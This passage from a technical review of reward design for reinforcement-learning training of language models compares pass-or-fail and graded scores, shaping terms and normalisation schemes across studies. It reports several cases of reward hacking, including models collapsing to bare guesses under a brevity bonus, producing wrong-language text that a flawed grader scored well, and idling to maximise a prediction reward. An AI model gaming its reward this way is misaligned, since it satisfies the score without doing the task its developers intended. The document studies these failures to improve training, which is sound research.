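| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt, three of the four pairs are level and pass-or-fail scoring leads in the other. With 16 attempts, pass-or-fail scoring leads in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Each of these figures has a sampling error of up to about 2.5 points, so no single gap is convincing. The agreement among the four pairs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs share their test problems. Still, the lead with 16 attempts is consistent with how the two scores treat risk. Measuring success over 16 attempts rewards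 a strategy that sometimes works completely, whereas training on the fraction favours one that reliably works in part.

Partial credit sped up the first phase of GRPO training on the DeepSeek model, but the lead shrank as training went on. With RLOO, the early lead was smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the spread of scores amplifies the advantages of partly correct programs while complete solutions are still rare. By the end, the two GRPO models solved almost the same training problems. Both solved 2,650 and neither solved 774, while the pass-or-fail model alone solved 52 and the partial-credit model alone solved 45.

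Two refinements did no better. Giving harder tests more weight led to 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16 attempts. Using partial credit for the first 256 updates and pass-or-fail scores afterwards led to 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as pass-or-fail scoring throughout.

A lack of different scores was not the problem. Among the untied groups in the partial-credit run, 77.5% had at least three distinct scores. To find out where those scores pushed the model, the researchers took 392 problems on which no rollout in the group had passed every test, but for which DeepSeek-R1 could supply a complete solution. They then measured the effect of a single small update:

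1. They computed the GRPO advantages of the 16 failed programs from the fraction of tests passed.
2. They changed the model's parameters by one small step in the direction that these advantages gave.
3. They compared the log-probability of the complete solution before and after the step.

The log-probability barely changed. Adding a reworded copy of the complete solution to the group clearly raised it, with either kind of score. That is unsurprising, since the update then included text very similar to the solution being measured. The test also tracks only one solution, written by a different model, so it could miss a gain in the probability of other correct programs. But it shows that partial credit moved the model very little towards this solution, while pass-or-fail scores would not have moved it at all.

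When the researchers updated on one rollout at a time, some rollouts in the same group made the complete solution more probable and others made it less probable, so their effects largely cancelled. The researchers then had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into repairable ones, which needed only a small fix, and dead ends, which used a different algorithm, were hopelessly inefficient or were fitted to the tests. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 groups. In 116 of these, the best-scoring dead end passed more tests than the best-scoring repairable program. In 57% of all 392 groups, at least one dead end had a positive advantage while a repairable program had a negative one.

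In one of their examples, the task is to multiply all the numbers in a grid except one. A brute-force program that divided an enormous product passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program was closer to the right method but scored lower because of a logical error. A shortcut that always scores 0.84 also has a higher average graded score than a correct method that the model can carry out only 80% of the time, scoring 0 otherwise.

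### Partial credit for completed stages

A study from engineering found a clear benefit from partial credit. Xue, He and colleagues (2026), in *OceanCoder*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs for OrcaFlex, a simulator for structures such as moorings and undersea pipelines. Their grader has four levels:

- 0 if the program fails checks of its format, syntax or safety;
- 0.1 if it passes those checks but does not run or does not deliver usable files;
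- 0.4 if it runs and delivers the files but fails an engineering check, for example because it models a cable of the wrong thickness;
- 1 if it passes everything.

The experiment used mean-only GRPO with groups of four, starting from a model already trained on 12,000 example programs. The starting model completed 46.8% of 665 test tasks. Training with four-level scores raised this to 51.4%, while training with pass/fail scores and otherwise identical settings left it at 46.5%. Most of the improvement came on tasks that changed only the numbers in a familiar type of simulation, where the success rate rose from 80.8% to 88.8%. On tasks that changed the simulation's structure, it rose from 10.7% to 11.3%.

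Xue and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that the extra levels break ties, but this seems incomplete given their own counts. Of 438 groups, 142 had nonzero advantages with four levels and 118 with pass-or-fail scores. If 118 groups with nonzero advantages brought no improvement, it is surprising that 24 more would bring almost five points.

The levels also change groups that were not tied. If one program succeeds and three fail at different stages, partial credit ranks the failures. If all three run but fail the engineering checks, the scores are 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the successful program's advantage is 0.45, down from 0.75 under pass/fail scoring. So the levels weaken the push towards success in some groups while adding information in others. With spread division, the advantage would be 1.73 with either scoring method. The reported standard deviations of about one point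 come from testing each finished model three times, so they do not measure how much a second training run would differ. Each model was also trained for only 57 updates.

### Partial credit from samples and word overlap

*R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares pass/fail and graded scores for translations. Its method trains a model to solve mathematics problems in languages other than English. During training, the model translates an English problem, then tries six times to solve the translation while reasoning in English. The pass/fail score is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. The graded score is 1 if the success rate is less than 0.2 below the rate on the original problem, 0.5 if it is lower but above zero, and 0 if every attempt fails.

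Qwen3-1.7B averaged 47.4% accuracy on a multilingual mathematics benchmark when trained with the pass-or-fail score, and 46.8% with the graded score. A gap this small could be chance, but calculation supports the researchers' suggested explanation, which is noise in the success rates. If the model solves a problem half the time, a success rate from six attempts has a standard error of 0.2, and the grader compares two such rates. Even a perfect translation would lose at least half its graded score about one time in five, but it would fail the pass-or-fail rule only if all six attempts failed, which happens 1.6% of the time.

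Making a score of 0 a more reliable sign of a bad translation mattered more than the number of score levels. A translation can score 0 because it is bad or because the problem is too hard for the model in any wording. The researchers kept only problems that the model had solved in at least a third of its attempts in English. This reduced the share of correct translations that scored 0 from 31.3% to 5.2%. Adding the filter to a simpler version of the method raised the benchmark result from 44.1% to 45.8%.

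For question answering, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide when to use a search engine or run code. They scored its final answers either by exact match with the reference or by token-F1, which measures word overlap. The average over five benchmarks was nearly the same, at 48.0 with exact match and 48.2 with token-F1. Token-F1 did better on factual questions, raising the score from 40.4 to 41.6 on HotpotQA and from 21.1 to 22.9 on MuSiQue, but worse on school mathematics and financial calculations.

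Token-F1 can give the same score to a nearly correct answer and a wrong one. If the reference is "Barack Obama", the answer "Obama" gets 2/3. If the reference is "12.5 million dollars", the answer "12.9 million dollars" also gets 2/3, even though the amount is wrong. These runs used PPO with a critic, so they did not divide by the spread of scores within a group, which could have amplified small differences in the score.

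### What separates the cases

Dividing by the spread of scores does not explain why the experiments disagree about partial credit. Partial credit brought no lasting gain with RLOO either, even though RLOO does not divide by the spread. It did help in OceanCoder's training, which also left out the division.

A more promising explanation is that graded scores help when a higher partial score means the model is closer to a full solution. Every successful program has to pass through OceanCoder's levels in order, since a program that does not run cannot pass an engineering check. But a program that passes 84% of the tests may be no closer to a full solution, because its method may be incapable of passing the rest. The token-F1 results also fit this explanation, since getting part of a name right is often a step towards the full name, while getting most of a number's digits right is not a step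 towards the right number.

The grader's precision also matters, because more levels help only if the grader can tell neighbouring levels apart. OceanCoder's checks compare saved simulation results with fixed tolerances, and they agreed with human inspection on all 100 programs in an audit. The graded translation score, by contrast, relied on two rough estimates.

In some tasks, the graded score is itself the goal, so partial credit is not an issue. *REVEALER* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trains models to judge whether each element of a text prompt appears in a generated image. The model gives each element a number between 0 and 1, and the main part of its score is 1 minus the average squared difference from the reference. With yes-or-no references, this rewards the model for reporting its uncertainty accurately. If an element has a 0.8 probability of being present, answering 0.8 earns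 0.84 on average, while answering 1 earns 0.80. A pass/fail score that checked only which side of 0.5 the number was on would give both answers the same credit.

Shi and colleagues chose squared differences to penalise large errors more heavily, but GRPO's division by the spread undoes part of this. Suppose that three of four rollouts are off by 0.1 on a single element and the fourth is off by 0.2. The fourth rollout gets an advantage of −1.73 on this part of the score, and it would get the same advantage if it were off by 0.9. On one benchmark, their best model reached 85.3% accuracy with reinforcement learning, compared with 72.2% with supervised fine-tuning. The training also rewarded correct formatting and accurate boxes around objects, so the improvement cannot be credited to graded scoring.

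For tasks with a reliable test of success, this evidence favours pass-or-fail scores as the default. Four pairs of runs and a measured mechanism support the case against partial test credit, but the evidence for stage-based credit is one short experiment. Stages are worth trying when most groups contain no success and each stage is necessary for the next. Developers who try them should judge the run by how often the model succeeds completely, both in one attempt and in several, because the average graded score can rise without either measure improving.

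### Measuring the judge's noise

Essays, summaries and advice have no reliable test of success, so a judge's graded score may be the only one available. Before training on it, a developer can measure how much of the difference between answers is noise:

1. Sample a normal group of rollouts for each of about a hundred training prompts.
2. Have the judge score every answer five times, and compute the variance of the five scores around their own mean, with 4 in the denominator. The average over all answers estimates the noise variance, $\sigma_e^2$.
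3. Take one score per answer and compute the variance within each group, with $G-1$ in the denominator. This estimates $\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2$.
4. Divide the noise variance by the group variance.

Suppose that the judge's repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.05, and that scores in a typical group of eight answers have a standard deviation of 0.06. The noise variance is 0.0025 and the group variance is 0.0036 × 8/7, or 0.0041, so noise makes up 61% of the variance in scores between answers. Averaging four judge runs per answer would cut the noise variance to a quarter and its share of the total to 28%, but would require four times as much grading.

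The average can hide large differences between prompts, so it helps to plot the ratio for each group. If the ratio is low in almost every group, graded scores are safe with or without spread division. If the score differences in many groups are mostly noise, mean-only GRPO keeps those groups' advantages small. Scoring on a few clearly defined levels can also help if repeated gradings of an answer usually give the same level. The ratio needs to be measured again during the run because it can rise as the answers become more alike, even if the judge's noise stays constant.

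Some judges run without random sampling, so they give the same answer the same score every time. A trivial change of wording may still move that score. Rephrasing the judge's instructions or reordering the rubric between gradings reveals this sensitivity. Repeated grading won't reveal a preference that the judge applies consistently, such as the bonus for bulleted lists. To find such preferences, someone has to read pairs of answers from groups with nearly tied scores and check whether the higher-scoring answer is better.

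## Scores that add up several goals

Most graders check more than one thing. A grader for programming tasks may subtract a little for long answers, and a judge of summaries may add a mark for readability to a mark for accuracy. The sum is a graded score, so near-ties can occur here too. When the answers in a group tie on the main component, their scores differ only in the minor ones, and a minor component such as a length penalty pushes the policy in the same direction in group after group.

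### How much each component counts

Write the total score as $r_i = \sum_k w_k c_{k,i}$, where $c_{k,i}$ is component $k$ of rollout $i$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Let $\sigma_k$ be the spread of that component within the group, and let $z_{k,i}$ be the rollout's distance from the component's group mean, measured in units of $\sigma_k$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread $\sigma$ of the total gives

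$$\hat A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma}\; z_{k,i}$$

Each component's influence is therefore proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores. Suppose a judge marks four summaries separately for accuracy and readability, and the grader adds the two marks with equal weights.

| Summary | Accuracy | Readability | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.82 |
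| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | +1.15 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | +0.82 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.15 |

Accuracy has a spread of 0.05 and readability a spread of 0.3, so readability counts six times as much. The update makes summary 3 more probable and summary 1 less probable, even though summary 1 is more accurate. If the marks mean that a 0.1 difference in accuracy separates a faithful summary from a misleading one, equal weights were a mistake.

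*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for very large groups. If the components are uncorrelated, the correlation between a component and the advantage equals the component's standard deviation divided by the total score's. In the example, this is 0.99 for readability and 0.16 for accuracy. The result also holds for mean-only GRPO, because dividing every advantage in a group by the same number doesn't change the components' relative influence.

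In their translation experiments, they trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Chinese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. Before training, 14.7% of the outputs were not in Chinese. After training, the share was 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with mean-only GRPO. This happened because the readability grader gave good marks to text in the wrong language, and the large spread of its scores made that flaw rewarding to exploit. Adding a large penalty for non-Chinese text reduced both figures to 1.2%.

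### When every rollout fails, the weight cancels

Dividing by the spread changes how much a component counts in one group compared with another. The extreme case is a group where every attempt fails and the score includes one shaping term, such as a length penalty. Let $c$ be the task score that all the failures share, $s_i$ the shaping term and $\lambda$ its weight.

1. The total score is $r_i = c + \lambda s_i$, and the group's mean is $c + \lambda \bar s$.
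2. The difference is $r_i - \bar r = \lambda(s_i - \bar s)$, so the task score has dropped out.
3. The spread of the total is $\lambda\sigma_s$.
4. The advantage is therefore

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

The weight has cancelled. If the term is a penalty, the signs flip and the sizes stay the same. Suppose the eight failed programs on prompt D are 100, 200 and so on up to 800 tokens long, and the grader subtracts $\lambda$ times the length in thousands of tokens.

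| Weight $\lambda$ | Scores on D | Shortest failure, divided | Shortest failure, mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 to −0.08 | +1.53 | +0.035 |
| 0.01 | −0.001 to −0.008 | +1.53 | +0.0035 |

Cutting the weight $\lambda$ tenfold has no effect on the divided advantages. The small constant $\delta$ in the denominator would eventually make them shrink as $\lambda$ falls, but if $\delta$ is one millionth, $\lambda$ has to fall to about 0.000004 before they halve.

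On prompt B, where four programs pass and four fail, the spread in scores comes almost entirely from the task. If the programs have the same set of lengths as before, and length is unrelated to success, being the shortest adds only 0.07 to a program's advantage with $\lambda = 0.1$, and 0.007 with $\lambda = 0.01$. Lowering the weight therefore weakens the length penalty on prompts where correctness already outweighs it, but leaves it at full strength on prompts where nothing else separates the scores.

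The proof holds only when the shaping term accounts for most of the group's spread. If the score also contains a second small term, such as a penalty for invalid commands, lowering $\lambda$ gives that term more influence, and dividing by the spread enlarges it in the same way. The weight also cancels in groups where every rollout passes. A length penalty in such a group favours short correct answers, which is usually intended, but it does so much more strongly than you would expect from its weight.

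### Phantom advantages

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, calls these enlarged differences among failures phantom advantages and measured what they do to a model. The score was

$$r = \text{outcome} - \lambda\,\min(\text{length}/512,\ 1)$$

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and length is in characters. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a correct answer scores at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0, so the total always ranks a correct answer above a wrong one.

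Yu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K for 40 steps, with five rollouts per prompt and 32 prompts per batch. Test accuracy was about 0.715 at the start. The experiment's three arms differed only in which groups had their advantages set to zero.

| Groups with advantages set to zero | Final accuracy, mean and standard deviation of four runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.080 ± 0.112 |
| Groups with tied total scores | 0.040 ± 0.008 |
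| Groups with tied outcomes | 0.754 ± 0.005 |

In the first two arms, the answers shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens. Filtering on the total score did not prevent this, because differences in length had broken nearly all the ties. While training was still going well, that filter removed about 2 of the 32 groups in a batch, compared with 16 to 24 for the outcome filter. In runs where Yu recorded the moment of collapse, the total-score filter removed all 32 groups only once the model was giving identical failed answers.

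A second test used the implementation of DAPO in verl, an open-source training library, where a setting determines which number the dynamic-sampling filter checks. Yu changed only that setting:

| Filter checks | Accuracy, start to end | Answer length in tokens, first to last step | Steps that needed a second round of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.716 to 0.160 | 266 to 14 | 0 of 40 |
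| Correctness | 0.714 to 0.763 | 271 to 310 | 29 of 40 |

The failing run produced no error or warning. The published DAPO recipe filters on correctness, so this problem arises only when someone switches the filter to a score that includes shaping terms. Zero replacement rounds on a task the model often fails is a useful warning sign.

Changing the weight $\lambda$ did not prevent the collapse. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the unfiltered runs ended at 0.055, 0.080 and 0.000, while the outcome-filtered runs ended at 0.764, 0.754 and 0.736. Larger weights sped up the collapse. Groups with both passes and failures can explain this, because the weight still matters there, but the cancellation in all-fail groups cannot.

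Two other shaping terms did no harm within 40 steps. When Yu reversed the length term so that the longest wrong response scored best, the three arms ended between 0.736 and 0.754. When wrong responses lost points only for lacking the expected answer marker, the arms ended between 0.736 and 0.769. Division enlarges these terms too, so the size of a phantom advantage does not determine the damage. Yu argues that extremely short responses leave out the answer, while padded or correctly formatted ones still have room for it. Shorter responses also fail more often, which creates more all-fail groups and so more pressure to be short.

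Removing spread division prevented the collapse even without a filter. On GSM8K, mean-only GRPO ended at 0.718 with no filter, 0.747 with the total-score filter and 0.738 with the outcome filter. Yu also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH problems. There, mean-only GRPO reached 0.675 with no filter and 0.639 with the total-score filter, while standard GRPO fell to zero in both cases. Yu reports that advantages in an all-fail group with scores from −0.30 to −0.05 typically reach about ±1.4 with division and ±0.12 without it. In a mixed group, they reach about ±0.7 without division.

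Only the three cells in the first table have four runs each, and three of those four used the same default seed. About 30 other cells, including the trainer test, the harmless terms and the mean-only rescue, were run once. All runs used one model family. The collapse is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was large and recurred at two scales, but differences of a few points between the healthy runs mean little.

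The risk depends on how often every answer in a group fails, so developers should measure the share of all-fail groups before they add a shaping term. A 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 91% of GSM8K produced at most one all-fail group in 32, so the length term had few such groups to affect. Yu recommends watching the share of all-fail groups and the average answer length during a run, because length changed before accuracy in the runs that collapsed.

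### A reward for prediction

A shaping term can look safe by a stricter test than having a small weight. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models as agents in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An agent had up to 50 steps and scored 10 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. At each step it also predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and a rule checked the prediction. If $\Phi_t$ is the accuracy of the prediction at step $t$, the extra reward was

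$$\lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. Over an episode these differences add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, which can never exceed 0.1 in size. Next to a success reward of 10, that seems negligible.

The training code, however, normalised individual steps rather than episode totals. It pooled the steps of all four rollouts in a group, up to 200 values, and computed one mean and one standard deviation from them. The bound on the total does not limit advantages computed this way. In an all-fail group, the spread came from small step-by-step changes in prediction accuracy and the occasional penalty for an invalid action. With $n-1$ in the denominator of the variance, one value among $n$ can lie at most $(n-1)/\sqrt n$ standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.5 for 4 values and 14 for 200. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in size, which would be impossible if the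 code had pooled only four totals.

The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34%, then fell to zero by step 85. Its prediction accuracy reached 100%, and every episode ran to the 50-step limit. The model had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. Wang names the result after the "dark room" puzzle in theories of the mind, the puzzle of why a creature that wants to avoid surprise does not sit in a dark room forever. Across ALFWorld and a shopping environment, all eleven runs that kept both this reward and the standard division by spread collapsed, whatever the model size, group size or weights.

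Wang tried $\lambda$ weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7 at 0.01 and 0.1 and 9 at 0.03, and success ended at 1% or less in every case. This is consistent with the cancellation, but the penalty for invalid actions was in the same pool and would also have produced large advantages at any $\lambda$. Wang attributes the collapse to the prediction reward because runs with the same penalty but no prediction reward did not collapse.

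The rescue changed one setting, from standard to mean-only GRPO. These are success rates on 140 games after training, for the 4-billion-parameter model and one seed:

| Prediction reward | Treatment of scores | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No | Standard GRPO | 42.9% |
| Yes | Standard GRPO | 0.7% |
| Yes | Mean-only GRPO | 52.9% |
| No | Mean-only GRPO | 57.9% |
| Yes | Standard GRPO, all-fail groups dropped | 40.7% |
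| Yes | Prediction reward normalised separately | 27.9% |

The prediction reward did not help even in the run that survived, since mean-only GRPO did at least as well without it. Wang calls dropping all-fail groups a partial rescue because that run finished about ten points below its baseline on the small checks during training. On the 140 games, the gap is only about two points, which could easily be due to chance.

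Removing the division after a collapse did not help. Wang switched one run to mean-only GRPO 70 steps after success had reached zero, and success stayed at zero for all 11 later checks. By then, all attempts failed in almost every group, so there were no successes left to reinforce.

Wang concludes from these runs that, under spread division, a shaping term is dangerous to the extent that it keeps varying within groups while its variation dominates the advantages. This criterion fits every collapse that the extra reward caused, but it also wrongly flagged a reward based on recalling earlier facts, which finished level with the baseline. Random noise with the same variance as the prediction reward cut success to 23% but not to zero, so a full collapse also seems to require a term that the model can control. Yet the recall reward and a reward for improvements in prediction accuracy met both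 conditions without causing a full collapse. Wang logged only batch averages, and so never measured the shaping term's share of the spread during the runs, although the criterion depends on it. Most arms had one seed, and all the models in the comparison came from one family.

The criterion still helps developers decide what to log. They can record $w_k\sigma_k/\sigma$ for each component, separately for groups with no successes, some successes and only successes, to see which component most influences the updates in each kind of group.

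### Normalising each component before adding

If large differences in spread cause the trouble, an obvious response is to put the components on the same scale first. Ichihara and colleagues do this in MO-GRPO, which divides each component by its own spread within the group and adds the results. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, add weights:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{c_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(c_k)}{\operatorname{std}(c_k)}$$

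GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) then subtracts the mean of these values over the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation, so that adding components does not make the updates larger. The table shows the formula's results for the four summaries before this batch step.

| Summary | Added first | Normalised first, equal weights | Normalised first, readability weighted 0.25 |
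|---|---|---|---|
| 1: accurate, hard to read | −0.82 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 2: accurate, readable | +1.15 | +2 | +1.25 |
| 3: less accurate, readable | +0.82 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 4: less accurate, hard to read | −1.15 | −2 | −1.25 |

The two components now count equally unless they are given different weights. The weights have to be applied after the normalising, because multiplying a component beforehand also multiplies its spread, and dividing by that spread cancels the weight. A weight applied afterwards keeps its effect even in an all-fail group. With a length weight of 0.1, the shortest failure on prompt D would get +0.15 instead of +1.53. The batch step could undo this only if nearly the whole batch consisted of such groups.

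Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured the imbalance. They trained a model without reference answers, rewarding it for agreement between its sampled answers and for confidence in its own tokens. When they added the two scores before normalising, the gradient from confidence was 10 to 20 times as large as that from agreement. When they normalised each score separately, the two gradients were roughly equal, and accuracy on GSM8K at step 280 was 67.2%, compared with 46.5% when they added the scores first.

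In one comparison from the GDPO paper, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call external tools, running each method five times and averaging the results. They used a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Mean-only GRPO | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Mean-only GRPO never learned the format, probably because correctness scores have a wider range than format scores. Mean-only GRPO also doesn't divide by the group's spread, which would enlarge format differences in groups where correctness is nearly tied. If so, the same enlargement that destroyed Yu's model is helpful here, because a correct format did not conflict with a correct tool call.

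In training on mathematics problems with a bonus for staying under 4,000 tokens, GDPO beat GRPO on AIME by 6.3 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 2.9 and 2.3 points for two larger ones. It also led to fewer overlong answers. All three models were still less accurate on AIME than before training, some only slightly, but most of their earlier answers had exceeded the limit. On programming tasks whose score had three components, models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but programs from the GDPO models crashed less often.

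For three models trained on English-to-Japanese translation, a judge model preferred MO-GRPO's output to the untrained model's in 69% to 89% of cases, and GRPO's in 36% to 66%. The 89% is puzzling, because neither of that model's two training scores changed by more than 0.01. When the Chinese experiment included the penalty for using the wrong language, MO-GRPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 2.5 points (74.0% against 71.5%). Separate normalising helped most when the grader's high-variance component had a flaw that the model could exploit.

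Liu and colleagues also argue that adding first loses information. With two rollouts, total scores of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as total scores of 0 and 2. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which applies the method to image captions, proves more generally that, for continuous scores, GRPO gives two answers with the same total the same advantage, however their components differ. But a developer who adds the components has declared those answers equally good, so treating them alike is correct. The argument holds only when the sum poorly represents what the developer wanted.

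Normalising each score separately can even reverse the ranking that the stated weights imply, because a result counts for more the rarer it is in its group. Suppose that four of eight answers are correct, and that only one answer, a wrong one, is in the right format. If correctness has a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.8, each correct answer totals 1 and the well-formatted wrong answer totals 0.8. After separate normalising, each correct answer's advantage is 1 − 0.8 × 0.38, or +0.70, but the well-formatted wrong answer's is −1 + 0.8 × 2.65, or +1.12.

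Dividing by the spread also raises the influence of a trivial or noisy component. If a judge's marks for politeness differ by only 0.001, they end up with the same influence as a real difference in correctness. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when goals differ in priority or graders differ in reliability. Applying a fixed weight after the division limits the component's influence in every group, whether the differences there are real or only noise. This may be why Wang's separately normalised prediction reward, although it no longer caused a collapse, still finished well below the baseline with both seeds tested.

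Conflicting components can also cancel out. If one rises exactly as the other falls, their normalised values add up to zero and the model learns nothing. Ichihara and colleagues came close to this when they combined a reward model that tends to score long answers higher with a score for matching a reference length. Training with MO-GRPO barely changed either score, which they consider the right outcome when two goals are equally important.

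### When the total itself favours failure

Yu's total always ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, but division distorted it. Other totals don't always rank correct answers higher, even before division. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, gave one point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. If a full solution takes more than 200 tokens and succeeds with probability $p$, it earns $p$ on average. A short guess earns at least 1, so it scores at least as much on average however good the model is at long solutions.

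The table gives the share of unseen problems solved in at least one of four attempts and the average answer length in tokens. In the last row, the score rewards brevity only when the answer is correct.

| Training score | Qwen3-1.7B | Length | Qwen3-4B | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Sum, standard GRPO | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
| Sum, mean-only GRPO | 0.174 | 29 | 0.212 | 9 |
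| Sum, MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 9 | 0.217 | 9 |
| Brevity paid only on success | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 |

The models trained on the sum wrote only a guess in an answer box. Neither dropping the division nor normalising the two components separately helped, because both methods still raised the total, which was higher for guesses. The paper proves, in a simplified setting with three kinds of answer, that any rule that treats the two components alike ends up favouring whichever one the model can obtain more reliably.

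GDPO's length bonus did far less damage because a model could solve most problems within its 4,000-token limit and earn both points. Before training on a summed score, a developer can use the current pass rate on hard prompts to estimate by hand the average total for an honest attempt and for the easiest shortcut.

Lowering the weight on brevity did not reliably prevent collapse. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, an honest long attempt scores higher on average than a short guess that is always wrong if $p$ is above 1/9. Both models still collapsed, to 0.202 and 0.213. Li and colleagues point to the cancellation in groups without a correct answer. But before training, the smaller model had solved only 14% of the problems in four attempts, so on most of them guessing still had the higher expected total. A mean-only run with the same weights would separate the two causes,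 but the paper does not include one.

### Remedies and what each gives up

Filtering on the task outcome prevents phantom advantages without changing the score. It also worked despite grader errors. When Yu flipped 15% of the outcomes at random, accuracy still reached about 0.756 in a single run. In the trainer test, filtering needed 1.7 times as many rounds of sampling. The filter requires a clear pass or fail, which essays and advice don't have. It doesn't correct a total score that favours guesses in groups with both correct and incorrect answers. It also discards groups in which every answer is correct, where a length penalty would help most.

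Awarding the shaping term only on success deals with both kinds of failure. Li and colleagues' version gives 0 to every wrong answer, 0.5 to a correct long one and 1 to a correct short one, so a group of all wrong answers is tied again. Correct long answers must still score above 0. When the researchers rewarded only answers that were both correct and short, the models collapsed to guesses as before. The working version lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points relative to training on correctness alone, but made answers 33% to 44% shorter. In GDPO's tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the same condition raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

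This remedy is useless if the shaping term is meant to help the model reach its first success, because unsolved prompts then give no signal. Dividing by the spread also still cancels the shaping term's weight in groups where every response passes, so lowering the weight does not reduce the pressure for brevity on prompts the model has mastered.

Dropping the division by spread gives each weight the same effect in every group. This suits a total that already ranks answers correctly and contains a small shaping term, as in Yu's and Wang's experiments. However, the developer loses any benefit that division gave on prompts of mixed difficulty, and the model may never learn a component with a narrow range, as happened with format in the tool-calling runs. The natural correction is to raise that component's weight, which has its full effect without division.

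Normalising each score separately makes most sense for learned graders whose scales are unknown or drift during a run. It discards the size of differences, so near-ties can no longer be recognised as unimportant, and the developer has to choose weights with each grader's reliability in mind. As a compromise, Ichihara and colleagues also tried estimating each component's mean and spread once, on an older set of translations, and using those fixed values for all groups. This prevented the model from exploiting the readability score and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. Fixed scales keep small differences small, but they require a pass over the data before training and can be wrong for new kinds of text.

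## Rescaling, shifting and capping scores

The scale of a total score is often arbitrary. One judge marks out of 1, another out of 10, and a learned reward model may return anything from −5 to 20. Whether the scale affects training depends on how the algorithm processes the scores.

### Three changes to the scores

The last column of the table represents algorithms that subtract each group's mean and then divide by a single spread computed from the whole batch.

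| Change | Raw REINFORCE | Mean-only GRPO | GRPO | Batch-level division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score × 10 | Update 10 times as large | Update 10 times as large | No change | No change |
| Every score + 5 | Same average update, much more noise | No change | No change | No change |
| Scores × 10 on one prompt | That prompt's update 10 times as large | That prompt's update 10 times as large | No change | That prompt counts 10 times as much relative to the others |

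In raw REINFORCE, multiplying the scores by 10 multiplies the update by 10. If only one prompt's scores are scaled up, only that prompt's update grows. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the average update, by the baseline argument, but it gives every rollout a strong upward push, and only the small differences between these pushes carry information. In the one-parameter model with a pass rate of 1/8, adding 5 raises the variance of a single rollout's contribution from 0.084 to 3.8.

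The other three algorithms subtract the group's mean, which removes the shift but not a factor of 10. Both kinds of scaling therefore affect mean-only GRPO just as they affect REINFORCE.

GRPO's division by the spread also removes the factor. Each group has its own divisor, so this holds even for a factor applied to a single prompt. Multiplying the scores on database migrations by ten therefore has no effect, whether or not the scores within a group are tied. To give those tasks more weight under GRPO, a developer has to multiply the advantages after the division or sample the tasks more often.

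Dividing by the spread of the whole batch cancels a factor that multiplies every prompt's scores, but not one that multiplies a single prompt's scores. In the batch of four programming prompts, the centred scores have a spread of 0.34, and the lone success on C gets an advantage of 2.56. Multiplying C's scores by 10 raises the batch's spread to 1.68. The advantage of the success on C then rises to 5.21, while all the advantages on A and B shrink to a fifth of their previous size.

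### What the optimiser absorbs

Most runs don't add the gradient to the parameters directly. AdamW, the usual optimiser for this kind of training, keeps two running averages for each parameter: $m$, of its gradient, and $v$, of its squared gradient. Apart from weight decay, which does not depend on the scores, it moves the parameter by

$$\xi\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

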